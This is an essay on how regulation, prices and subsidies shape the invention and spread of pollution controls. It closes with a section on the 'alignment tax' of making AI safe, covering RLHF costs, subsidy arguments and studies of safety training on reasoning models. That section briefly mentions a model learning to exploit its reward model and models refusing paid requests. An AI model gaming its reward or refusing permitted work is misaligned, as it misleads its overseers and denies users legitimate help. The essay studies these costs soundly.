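A scrubber brings almost no benefit to the company that buys it, so without a penalty no fall in price is enough. But if going without one costs a company $50 million in fines, no company would buy a scrubber at $100 million and every company would at $1 million. Price can therefore matter a great deal for add-ons, but only once something else gives companies a reason to buy them. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) write in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that government entirely defines the market for pollution controls, because the equipment produces nothing of economic value by itself.

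### Sulphur scrubbers

Most scrubbers spray a coal plant's exhaust with wet limestone, which binds the sulphur dioxide. London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926, and the US government was funding research on controlling sulphur dioxide by 1955. Yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants.

Early American air pollution laws paid for research, but none set national limits until the Clean Air Act of 1970. Inventors filed no more than four US patents a year on controlling sulphur dioxide before 1970, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the US rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

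A stricter rule in 1979 required new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, explains that, besides reducing pollution, Congress wanted to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal, who would have lost work if power companies had switched to cleaner coal.

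Taylor and colleagues tested whether rules or public research spending better explained the number of patents each year. In their longest dataset, rules explained 39 percent of the variation and research spending 4 percent. The rules included a bill that Congress debated in 1987 but never passed. Taylor and colleagues counted it because inventors had expected it to pass.

This comparison is probably unfair to public research, which can take years to produce a patent. The researchers also had to judge when inventors were responding to a rule, and those judgments may have improved the fit. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded a test site with three prototype scrubbers, and the researchers describe that site as key to the design now used worldwide. But the jump in patents after 1970 is hard to explain without the new law.

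Scrubbers improved a lot once companies had to use them. Early ones clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies then hired chemical engineers and trained specialist operators. Running costs fell by 17 percent each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, a rate similar to that of many ordinary products. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved in about twenty years. Most of these improvements came before 1990.

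The 1979 rule applied only to new plants and to old ones that underwent major changes, so companies had a reason to keep their old plants running. They bought fewer scrubbers than the industry had expected.

In 1990 Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits, one for each ton of sulphur dioxide emitted. Companies could cut emissions however they liked, and many switched to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to transport after the government deregulated the railways. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers accounted for only 45 percent of the reductions in 1995, and fuel switching for the rest.

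The permits also changed which scrubbers companies bought. Under the 1979 rule, a company gained nothing by removing more sulphur than the law required, and 44 percent of the scrubbers installed removed exactly 90 percent of it. Under the permit system, a company that removed more sulphur could sell the permits it no longer needed, and 73 percent of the scrubbers installed removed at least 95 percent.

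Popp finds that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, while later patents improved both running costs and sulphur removal. A typical earlier patent saved a plant only about $4,000 a year, compared with an average running cost of $3 million. But inventors were producing about 70 patents a year, enough to cut that cost by roughly 9 percent.

Taylor and colleagues doubt that permits led to more invention than the older rules did, because the best scrubbers could already remove 95 percent of sulfur dioxide by 1989. Popp's result for the permit era also rests on only 26 scrubbers. Permits may mostly have given companies a reason to buy good scrubbers that already existed.

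### Nitrogen oxides

Pollution controls for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, are a clearer test of whether a technology spreads once it is available. Japan and Germany set strict limits on these gases long before the United States did, and their engineers developed equipment that uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove 80 to 90 percent of them from a plant's exhaust. American companies could have bought it, but none of their coal plants used it until the early 1990s.

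In *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion*, Popp (2010) followed 996 boilers at American coal plants from 1990 to 2003. Some eastern states had agreed on much stricter limits than those in the rest of the country.

| States | Limits on nitrogen oxides | Boilers that treated their exhaust in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Strict from 1999, stricter from 2003 | 33% |
| Other eastern states in the later programme | Strict limits planned for 2003 | 13% |
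| Rest of the country | Mostly weaker limits | 2.5% |

Companies in all three groups could buy the same equipment, so its availability can't explain the differences. Popp also adjusted for the age and size of the boilers, the type of coal and the owner's revenue. In the northeastern states, just knowing that strict limits were coming made owners seven to fourteen times as likely to install the equipment on a boiler in a given year. Most boilers in the middle group that got the equipment got it in 2003, the year the new limits were due to begin.

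A cheaper option was to change how the coal burns, which cuts nitrogen oxides by 30 to 40 percent. The share of boilers with such changes rose from 16 percent in 1990 to 67 percent in 2003. Better technology did help these changes spread. Popp estimates that each year's new inventions made adoption 40 to 50 percent more likely on average, but that a limit on emissions per unit of fuel made it about five times as likely.

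This is strong evidence that invention alone doesn't make add-ons spread. It doesn't directly show whether they would spread if they cost almost nothing, because treating the exhaust was still expensive.

Hounshell and colleagues found that inventors in Japan, Germany and the United States developed new controls for nitrogen oxides only after their governments set strict rules. Later versions of the catalytic controls cost less to build and run.

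### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, spray cans and cleaning fluids. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The replacements for CFCs are substitutes rather than add-ons, but buying them was economically much like buying a scrubber. A buyer who paid more for a replacement did not get a better refrigerator, and almost all of the benefit went to other people.

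Chemical companies began looking for replacements for CFCs in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much, and there was little sign that governments would restrict CFCs further. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

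Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared the number of US patents that mentioned any of 14 promising replacements with the number on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before the treaty, each replacement appeared in about five patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 the treaty added about 21 a year, an increase of almost 400 percent. Another method, which treats the 14 chemicals as a group and constructs a closer comparison group for them, gives an increase of 135 percent. Both estimates are large, but they include the effects of the amendments and of the national laws that followed.

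The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, claims that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so the treaty was largely in their interest. The economist Scott Barrett's theory of environmental treaties similarly predicts that many countries will join a treaty only when cutting pollution is cheap, in which case they would have done much of it anyway.

Dugoua replies that companies with finished replacements would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor could. But patents rose gradually over the next few years. Of the companies that patented replacements after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents. Two of the largest manufacturers, DuPont and Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks of the treaty, so they probably had a head start.

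The rival view seems to be right about the first cuts. Spray cans could use pumps instead of CFCs, and factories could recycle the chemicals or use less of them. Companies already produced one replacement on a large scale, though it was too toxic for many uses. These options made a 50 percent cut look affordable in 1987. They weren't enough for a complete phase-out, because refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals that manufacturers still had to test and learn to make cheaply. Cheap options therefore helped governments agree on the first treaty, which then led companies to develop the substitutes needed for the stricter ones.

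### Seat belts

A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so it should sell more easily than a scrubber. Carmakers' early experience was mixed. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay proposing rewards for AI companies that invest in safety, recounts that Ford offered belts for an extra $9 in 1956. The safety campaign gave Ford no advantage over its competitors, and the company scaled it back. In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let other carmakers use the design, and it went on to build one of the world's best-known car brands.

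Arbel takes Volvo's success as evidence that safety can sell, and it probably can to some buyers. But one company's success doesn't show that most buyers would pay for safety, and we can't tell how much of Volvo's reputation came from the belt. Federal law required belts in new American cars nine years after Volvo made its belt standard.

That rule put belts in cars but didn't make people wear them. In 1984, when most cars on the road had belts, only about 14 percent of American drivers used them. Putting one on is free, takes a couple of seconds and could save the driver's life, but most drivers passed it up, like the families in Michigan who turned down free insulation.

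New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts in 1984, and most other states soon followed. Use rose to about half by 1990 and is now about 90 percent. The timing suggests that the laws caused much of the increase, although publicity campaigns and changing habits surely helped. New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to wear belts. Its rate is well below the national average, but most people there wear them.

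A carmaker's offer of seat belts reached the buyers who already cared about safety, and the rule for manufacturers put belts in everyone else's cars. Most people started wearing them only after a law required it. Making belts cheaper would have done little to get people to wear them, because wearing one was already free.

### Pasteurised milk

Heating milk kills the bacteria that cause typhoid and tuberculosis. This protects the family that drinks the milk and the neighbours who might catch a disease from them. But shoppers couldn't see bacteria, so a dairy that heated its milk couldn't easily prove that the milk was safer.

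In 1893 Nathan Straus, a department store owner, opened a depot in New York that sold pasteurised milk cheaply to poor families. His subsidised depots showed that people would drink it. Commercial dairies had another reason to pasteurise, since heated milk takes longer to go sour. As they invested in equipment, the process became cheaper. Chicago made pasteurisation compulsory in 1908, except for milk from cows that had passed a tuberculosis test, and other cities later passed similar laws.

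Pasteurised milk gives more support than scrubbers do to the hope that a technology can become cheap before the law requires it. Charity paid for the early customers' milk, dairies gained a product they could sell, and many dairies already knew how to pasteurise by the time cities made it compulsory. The laws still mattered because raw milk remained on sale and was cheaper to produce. It is hard to say how many lives each step saved, partly because cities were cleaning up their drinking water at the same time, which also reduced typhoid.

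### How rules and costs affect each other

Suppose a device removes pollution at a cost of $40 a ton, and each ton does $30 of harm. A government that compares the cost with the harm won't require the device. If the cost falls by 17 percent with each doubling of use, as scrubbers' running costs did, two doublings bring it to about $28, and requiring the device becomes worthwhile. But without a requirement nobody buys the device, so use never doubles and the cost stays at $40.

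A government that cares more about the problem can escape this trap by acting first, as Japan and Germany did with nitrogen oxides. A modest rule can also create the first customers, as the Montreal Protocol did, and public money can pay for early versions, as it did for the prototype scrubbers.

Lower costs then make a rule easier to pass and defend. For scrubbers, this was partly because the law required the EPA to base its 1971 standard for new plants on technology already shown to work. Power companies sued, arguing that scrubbers didn't qualify. The agency responded by spending much more on research to prove that scrubbers were practical and affordable.

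*Trade, Technology, and the Environment* provides some evidence from other countries by examining when they began to regulate sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal plants. Its results support the idea that developing countries regulate earlier when trade gives them easier access to pollution controls. But countries that trade more may also face more foreign pressure to clean up, so easier access may not be the only reason they regulate earlier.

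The evidence that rules spread add-ons and lead to better ones is much stronger than the evidence that falling costs lead to rules. Patents rose sharply after new rules on both sulphur dioxide and CFCs, and American power companies facing different limits made very different choices about the same equipment. The evidence about falling costs comes mostly from individual histories, in which other things changed too. By the time governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, for example, replacements looked more practical, but scientists had also found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and shown that CFCs caused it.

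A rule can create a market before it takes effect, but only if inventors expect it. In the 1980s, many expected Congress to require cheap, moderately effective scrubbers at old coal plants, and scrubber patents reached one of their peaks in 1988. In 1990, Congress instead chose a permit system that favoured low-sulphur coal and a small number of highly effective scrubbers. The expected market for the cheap scrubbers disappeared, and companies that had invested in them got little in return.

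## Can prices and policy change what gets invented?

Inventors worked on scrubbers and CFC replacements because they expected future laws to make them profitable. If governments can change such expectations, they could push research towards a clean technology until it can compete by itself, and may not have to pay for it forever.

In economics, "directed technical change" is the theory of how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies get invented. Climate economists initially assumed that technology improved at its own pace, and recommended a carbon tax that rose gradually. According to the review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), their advice can change a lot if they instead assume that research responds to profit.

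### How a lead reinforces itself

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In the model, an economy makes everything from two inputs, a dirty one that pollutes, such as fossil energy, and a clean one that doesn't. Producers of each input use their own kind of machine, and scientists choose which kind to improve. A scientist who succeeds gets a short patent, and after it expires anyone can build on the improvement.

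The results depend mostly on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which the ratio of clean to dirty inputs used rises when the relative price of clean inputs falls by 1 percent. If that price falls by 10 percent, the ratio rises by 5 percent when ε is 0.5 and by 37 percent when ε is 3, and it almost triples when ε is 10. Inputs with an ε above 1 are substitutes, like coal and solar power, and those with an ε below 1 are complements, like cars and tyres.

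If research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, a scientist compares the profits roughly like this:

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (p꜀ / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L꜀ / L_d) × (A꜀ / A_d)

Here p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers producing it, A is the productivity of its machines, and α is the share of income spent on machines, which the model sets at a third. The three terms pull in different directions:

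- **Price effect.** The input with worse machines is scarcer and sells for more, which makes improving those machines more profitable.
- **Market-size effect.** A better machine earns more when more workers use it.
- **Past research.** Each success improves a machine by the same percentage, so it adds more to a machine that is already good.

Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones.

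| Effect on clean profits relative to dirty | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.25 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Past research | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Market size | × 1.26 | × 0.89 | × 0.40 |
| Total | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

In the model, the price effect and the effect of past research cancel out, so market size determines where research goes. When clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, most buyers choose the better technology, so scientists work on improving it and it gets further ahead. Without policy, all research goes to dirty machines, and pollution eventually causes a disaster.

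If ε is 3, a subsidy that raises the profits from clean research by a little over 150 percent gets scientists to switch from dirty research to clean. If clean machines then improve by 2 percent a year, the growth rate the model assumes, and dirty ones do not improve, clean machines catch up after 35 years. From then on, clean machines have the larger market, and scientists keep improving them without a subsidy.

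Waiting makes it harder for clean technology to catch up. If the government delays for ten years while dirty machines improve by 2 percent a year, catching up takes 45 years instead of 35.

Scarcity could also redirect research, because a fuel that is running out becomes more expensive. But American coal reserves that companies can recover with current technology would last about 470 years at the current rate of use.

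### When redirecting research is enough

Even if every scientist works on clean machines, pollution may keep growing. Better clean machines lead people to switch away from the dirty input, but they also make everyone richer, and richer people buy more of everything. Once clean technology is far ahead, the use of the dirty input changes in proportion to:

A꜀^(1 − ε(1−α))

| ε | Change in dirty use when clean productivity doubles |
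|---|---|
| 1.25 | +12% |
| 1.5 | 0% |
| 3 | −50% |
| 10 | −98% |

A temporary research subsidy can therefore prevent disaster only if ε is at least 1/(1−α) (1.5 here) and the government starts before the damage has gone too far. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy can redirect all research, but pollution still grows, so the government has to keep intervening. If the inputs are complements, the economy can't keep growing without using more of the dirty input.

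Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that only reduces pollution from existing machines, such as work on scrubbers. Subsidies for this research have to be permanent, because the cleaner machine never becomes the more profitable one to improve. These subsidies also slow economic growth by drawing scientists away from work that raises productivity.

The economists tried values of 3 and 10 for ε rather than estimating it, reasoning that clean and fossil energy can do the same jobs. Under the best policy, clean inputs make up 90 percent of production within 30 years if ε is 10. If ε is 3, this takes more than a century, even when research switches to clean technology immediately.

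They note that renewable energy is a close substitute only if people can store and transport it efficiently. The elasticity of substitution probably falls as solar fills the midday market and rises as batteries get cheaper, so the case for a temporary subsidy depends partly on progress in storage.

### A tax and a subsidy

The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidy gives future producers better clean machines. A tax alone can also redirect research, by shrinking the market for dirty machines, but it has to be much higher. In one case, with ε at 10, it has to start 40 times higher than it would alongside the subsidy.

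That figure sounds worse than it is because the best tax in that case is already very low, since the subsidy moves production to clean inputs so quickly. In the model, relying on a tax alone usually does less harm than delaying action. With ε at 10 and a very low discount rate, a ten-year delay does as much harm as losing 8.5 percent of consumption.

### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s were an early test of whether prices influence what researchers work on. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded. He measured each energy technology's share of all domestic patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting wouldn't look like a response to energy prices. He also estimated how useful existing knowledge was to inventors from the citations in later patents.

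Inventors responded quickly to higher energy prices. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) reports that applications for solar patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. Across 11 technologies, a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5 percent, and more than half of the effect came within five years. In related work, Popp found that new inventions accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. Businesses achieved the rest in other ways, such as using more labour or equipment instead of energy.

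But patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. According to Popp's 1999 draft, political support for energy research was highest in those years, so a loss of support doesn't explain the early fall in patenting. Later inventors cited the newer patents less often, which suggests that the easiest ideas had already been found.

This is a problem for the 2012 model, which assumes that each success adds the same percentage however much scientists have already discovered. If ideas run out, a leading technology may not keep its advantage as easily, but a subsidised competitor may stall before it catches up.

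Popp's work supports paying for research. The median energy patent in his study of 13 industries saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, compared with about $2.25 million of research spending per patent. The inventor receives only part of that benefit. But he chose industries that use a lot of energy, so research in other industries may save less.

### Fuel prices and car patents

It is hard to separate the effect of fuel prices from other changes at the same time using national figures. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most worthless ones. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on combustion engines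 as dirty.

Companies faced different fuel prices because they sold cars in different countries. The researchers estimated where each company expected to sell by looking at where it had sought patents before 1986. If a company had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the American price would count twice as much as the German price in its average, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Fuel taxes caused much of the difference in prices between countries.

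A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The dirty group included inventions that save fuel in ordinary engines. When the researchers counted these separately, the same price rise was associated with 3 percent more fuel-saving patents and 8 percent fewer of the other engine patents. Some inventors therefore responded to expensive fuel by improving ordinary engines.

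The study also found that companies tend to stick with what they know. Suppose two carmakers are identical except that one has twice the stock of engine patents. The estimates imply it will produce 47 percent more new engine patents than its rival, but only 10 percent more clean ones. Companies also produced more clean patents when their inventors worked in countries where other companies were doing clean research. These findings support the idea that a technology's lead reinforces itself.

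Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon tax of $50 a ton adds roughly 45 cents to the price. At $4.50 a gallon that is a 10 percent increase, enough to raise clean car patents by about a tenth. The same tax would raise the running cost of the coal plant in the earlier example from $35 to about $85 per MWh. A uniform carbon price therefore raises the cost of coal power by a much larger percentage than the price of petrol, so carmakers may need some other incentive.

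Public spending on clean transport research had no detectable effect on patents, which Aghion and colleagues call surprising. The estimate is fairly precise, since a 10 percent increase in spending changes clean patents by at most half a percent in either direction. This result doesn't refute the case for research subsidies, because the subsidy in the 2012 model goes to the profits of successful inventors, while these governments mostly funded research directly. But it makes fuel prices look like the more reliable way to influence carmakers.

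### Shale gas

A cheaper fossil fuel can have the opposite effect on research. Between 2007 and 2018, new drilling methods increased American shale gas production more than twelvefold. Gas replaced a lot of coal in power plants and emissions from electricity fell, so many people saw gas as a bridge to clean energy.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, argue that cheap natural gas also delayed the move to clean energy. Renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. Using data from 32 countries, they found that when the gas price was 1 percent lower, the ratio of green to fossil patents was about 0.25 percent lower.

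By that estimate, halving the price of gas would reduce the ratio by only 16 percent, so cheap gas probably explains a minority of the decline. The estimate may be too low, because it leaves out changes in gas prices and research that affected every country at once. But renewable patents also fell in France and Germany, which don't produce shale gas. The economists reply that European inventors also sell to America, but accept that inventors may have run out of easy ideas. Competition from Chinese solar panels is a less likely explanation, because American wind patents fell too.

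They then add the response of research to a model of American electricity. In the model, the boom reduces emissions by about 4.5 percent at first, but by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher than they would have been without it. If policy stays as it was between 2006 and 2020, the country never completes the switch to clean power. If the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, are permanent, it completes the switch, but decades late. Congress cut many of those subsidies short in 2025.

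The short-run fall in emissions is much better established than the long-run rise. Solar power kept getting much cheaper after 2010 even though American inventors were filing fewer green patents, so patent filings in one country may be a poor guide to how fast clean energy improves. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that cheap gas could have left people better off if the government had also taxed carbon and subsidised clean technology more heavily. In that case, the harm comes from letting gas compete with clean energy while its pollution is mostly untaxed.

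### Subsidies or carbon prices

More clean patents don't guarantee the lower emissions that governments want. In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) looked for unusually large falls in emissions in 41 countries and checked which of 1,500 policies had come shortly before them. They found 63 successful interventions, which together cut carbon dioxide emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tons. Many combined several policies, often including taxes and other price incentives.

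Many of the other policies may have worked, because the method detects only large, fairly sudden falls in emissions and would miss a policy that worked slowly. It would also miss most of what Germany's solar subsidies achieved, because cheaper panels reduced emissions years later and mostly in other countries.

For renewables, subsidies almost certainly did more than carbon prices. On the figures used earlier, a power company in 2010 would have replaced an existing coal plant with solar only if the carbon price reached about $365 a ton. The carbon price in Europe's market was less than €10 a ton from 2012 to 2017. At that price, burning a little less coal and a little more gas is cheaper than buying solar panels. A guaranteed price for solar power gave panel manufacturers customers without making every other use of energy far more expensive.

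Defenders of carbon pricing can reply that a low price is a poor test of it. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Ex-post Evaluations on the Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions. The reductions ranged from 5 to 21 percent, or 4 to 15 percent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Most of the schemes did so with low prices.

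Both arguments are sound because they apply to different stages of a technology's development. A carbon price mainly changes the choice between technologies that already cost about the same. In 2010 solar still cost far more than its competitors, so it needed its own support. Now that solar is cheap, a moderate carbon price can close coal plants that would keep running under another solar subsidy.

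### When steering has worked

Inventors need to know what will earn them money, which is easier if the government can measure what it wants. Officials can measure the sulphur leaving a smokestack and tax the carbon in a gallon of petrol. But inventors tend to work on whatever the chosen measure rewards. The fixed American standard for scrubbers led them to make scrubbers cheaper to run but no more effective. Between 1980 and 2004, when the incentive to save fuel was weak, the horsepower of American cars rose by 80 percent and their fuel efficiency by only 6.5 percent. Engineers had improved engines a great deal, but mostly used the gains to make cars bigger and more powerful.

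For a temporary policy to be enough, a clean technology also has to be a close enough substitute for the dirty one that better versions of it take customers away. Otherwise the government has to keep paying or enforcing a rule, as it does with scrubbers. That can still work, as the fall in sulphur pollution shows.

A policy also encourages invention only if inventors expect it to last until they have something to sell. A company deciding in 2023 whether to start a ten-year project had to guess whether Congress would keep the climate subsidies, and Congress cut many of them two years later. Laws that are hard to repeal and contracts that guarantee a price for 20 years can therefore encourage more invention than a larger payment that the government must renew every year.

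Finally, support has to continue until the clean technology can compete. American inventors responded to the oil crisis within two or three years, but the government withdrew most of its support for solar in the 1980s, long before it could compete. In the 2012 model, scientists go back to research on dirty technology if a subsidy ends that early. Solar recovered because other governments took over, so no single country had to pay for all the support it needed.

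## Does making AI safer cost developers anything?

Solar power needed decades of public support before it could compete. Some AI safety work may not need such support, because it also makes the product better. Other safety work makes a product slower, more expensive or less useful.

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from making an AI system safe. It is negative when safety work improves the product. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services a year and spends $400 million on the computing to run them. It could pay the tax in four ways:

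| Form of the tax | Example | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | 3% of sales go to a rival whose model is better at maths | $30 million |
| Added computing | A second model checks every answer, using 5% more computing | $20 million |
| Delay | Safety tests postpone the launch by a month | $83 million |
| Refused business | The model turns down 1% of paid requests | $10 million |

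These figures are made up, but they show that a test score may be a poor guide to the total cost. Published measurements mostly cover lost performance, because outsiders can test it. Usually only the company knows what a month's delay would cost.

### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If someone asks it a question at this stage, it may reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more useful in three steps:

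1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In the usual version, the scores r predict people's choices through this formula:

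chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. The penalty in the third step matters because a model that drifts too far may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Researchers developed RLHF partly to make models less toxic and dangerous. It also taught models to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which customers wanted, so the leading developers all adopted it. Jan Leike, who worked on the method at OpenAI, estimated that it accounted for 5 to 20 percent of the total cost of GPT-3 Instruct, an early model trained this way. But it made the product much better, so the benefits to OpenAI almost certainly outweighed the cost.

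According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging different versions of a model recovered much, but not quite all, of the loss.

### The comparison with clean energy

AE Studio's 2025 essay treats RLHF as a precedent for other alignment methods. Developers adopted it because they needed it to compete, whether or not they cared about alignment. AE Studio expects the same to happen with other methods, since a model that reliably does what people want is more valuable. Methods that are still expensive could become cheaper with early investment, as solar panels did. AE Studio therefore calls on the US government to fund neglected alignment research, including long shots that companies ignore.

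AE Studio accepts that some methods will always cost something, and that today's methods probably won't be enough for superintelligent systems. It also lists ten studies as examples of alignment improving performance. One of these, by Lin and colleagues, is about reducing a loss of performance. That study is useful, but it is weak evidence that alignment gives a company an advantage.

One reader objected that the argument assumes nobody will build a dangerous superintelligent system soon. AE Studio replied that it hoped there was enough time but didn't know. Solar power took more than 60 years to go from the first practical cell to unsubsidised contracts. Developers can adopt a new training method much faster than manufacturers can build factories, but a research programme that takes ten years is little use if dangerous systems arrive in five.

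Another reader worried that AI companies would collect the subsidies by describing ordinary product work as safety research. Suppose a company already plans to spend $50 million on making its model follow instructions. If it calls this alignment research and receives a $20 million grant, it may do the same work as before, and the public gets nothing for its money. This problem is worse if AE Studio's main argument is right, because the more alignment work pays for itself, the more of it companies would do without grants. Limiting grants to neglected research would help, but officials would still have to judge which research companies would have neglected.

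### What happened in Georgetown

AE Studio cites Georgetown, Texas, as an example of selfish motives leading to a good result. The conservative city chose renewable electricity because it expected wind and solar to be cheaper than fossil fuels and more stable in price. The essay doesn't cover how that decision turned out.

The city of Georgetown signed 20- and 25-year contracts for more wind and solar power than it needed. It expected demand to grow and any surplus to sell at high market prices. But fracking kept gas cheap, which kept electricity cheap too. In 2018 the city bought 57 percent more electricity than its customers used, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, and sold the surplus at a loss.

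Suppose the city paid $40 per MWh for 1,067,000 MWh, its customers used 678,000, and it sold the rest for $25 per MWh. After subtracting the revenue from those sales, each MWh its customers used cost the city about $49. If the market price had been $55, each would have cost about $31.

Georgetown initially budgeted $42 million for power in the 2018 fiscal year but spent $53.7 million, according to Schneider Engineering's *City of Georgetown Electric Resource Management Assessment Report* (2019). *How 100% renewables backfired on a Texas town* (Klump, 2019) reports that the average home's monthly bill rose by about 22 percent in 2019 and that the city sued to cancel its solar contract. Later that year, the city stopped claiming to be 100 percent renewable because it had sold the credits that supported the claim, according to an update to its *Why Georgetown is 100 percent renewable* (City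 of Georgetown, 2019).

Officials blame the amount of power they bought, not the type, in City of Georgetown's *FAQ Georgetown Energy Contracts*. They seem mostly right. The city manager told Utility Dive that the gas contracts were the most expensive, and the city expected to save over $10 million a year when the last one expired. The type of power probably mattered a little, since an analyst told Klump that surplus wind power often sells for less than midday solar.

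Georgetown is a poor example of the market producing a good result by itself, though it doesn't show that wind power was a bad buy. The city estimated that its wind power could have cost 20 percent more without federal tax credits, and Texas had put about $7 billion into power lines. The savings also depended on a forecast of gas prices that was wrong. An AI company that invests in alignment because it expects customers to pay for it is also relying on a forecast that could be wrong.

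### Windfalls, and taxes that change

An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects to help align powerful future AI and also to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. The company Elicit gives the example of its own research assistant, which breaks a research task into small steps that people can check. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they have a reason to pay for accuracy. Elicit has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible for work where mistakes are expensive.

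Companies can only choose among the methods they know about. A company that discovers a safer method that also benefits its business may keep it secret to stay ahead, so its rivals may continue to use riskier methods. Publishing such discoveries could make AI safer even if nobody's motives change.

The tax can also change as AI becomes more capable. A "safety tax function" describes how:

tax at capability C = total safety investment needed at C ÷ total investment in reaching C

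Some safety problems need solving only once. For example, builders who have fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings. Other problems keep growing, as in computer security, where each new system gives attackers new ways in. The safety tax could also rise to a peak and then fall. The figures below are made up.

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed: solved once | Keeps growing | Peaks |
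|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.05 billion (5%) |
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion (1%) | $1 billion (10%) | $4 billion (40%) |
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion (0.1%) | $10 billion (10%) | $10 billion (10%) |

A developer that always spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability will have enough in the first two cases. In the third, it will be $3 billion short at the middle stage, even though its budget looked generous at the start.

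Supporters of this idea suspect that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. This is a guess, since nobody has tested such systems. If it is right, the tax will be highest just as mistakes become most dangerous, and the low cost of making today's models safer will be a poor guide to later costs.

### What safety training does to reasoning

The best measurements of lost performance come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One set of refusals came with long reasoning, and another repeated the same short thought each time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used short refusals, but had a model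 rewrite them in its own words before training on them. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on safety and on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time.

| Model and training | Average score on general tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Huang and colleagues, 32 billion parameters** | | |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60% |
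| Then long refusals | 56.3 | 31% |
| Or short refusals | 32.5 | 1% |
| **Xie and colleagues, 7 billion parameters** | | |
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 55% |
| Short refusals | 18.5 | 1% |
| Short refusals, rewritten by the model | 48.7 | 2% |
| **Sun and colleagues, 14 billion parameters** | | |
| Before safety training | 73.4 | 23% |
| Combined training | 73.8 | 0% |

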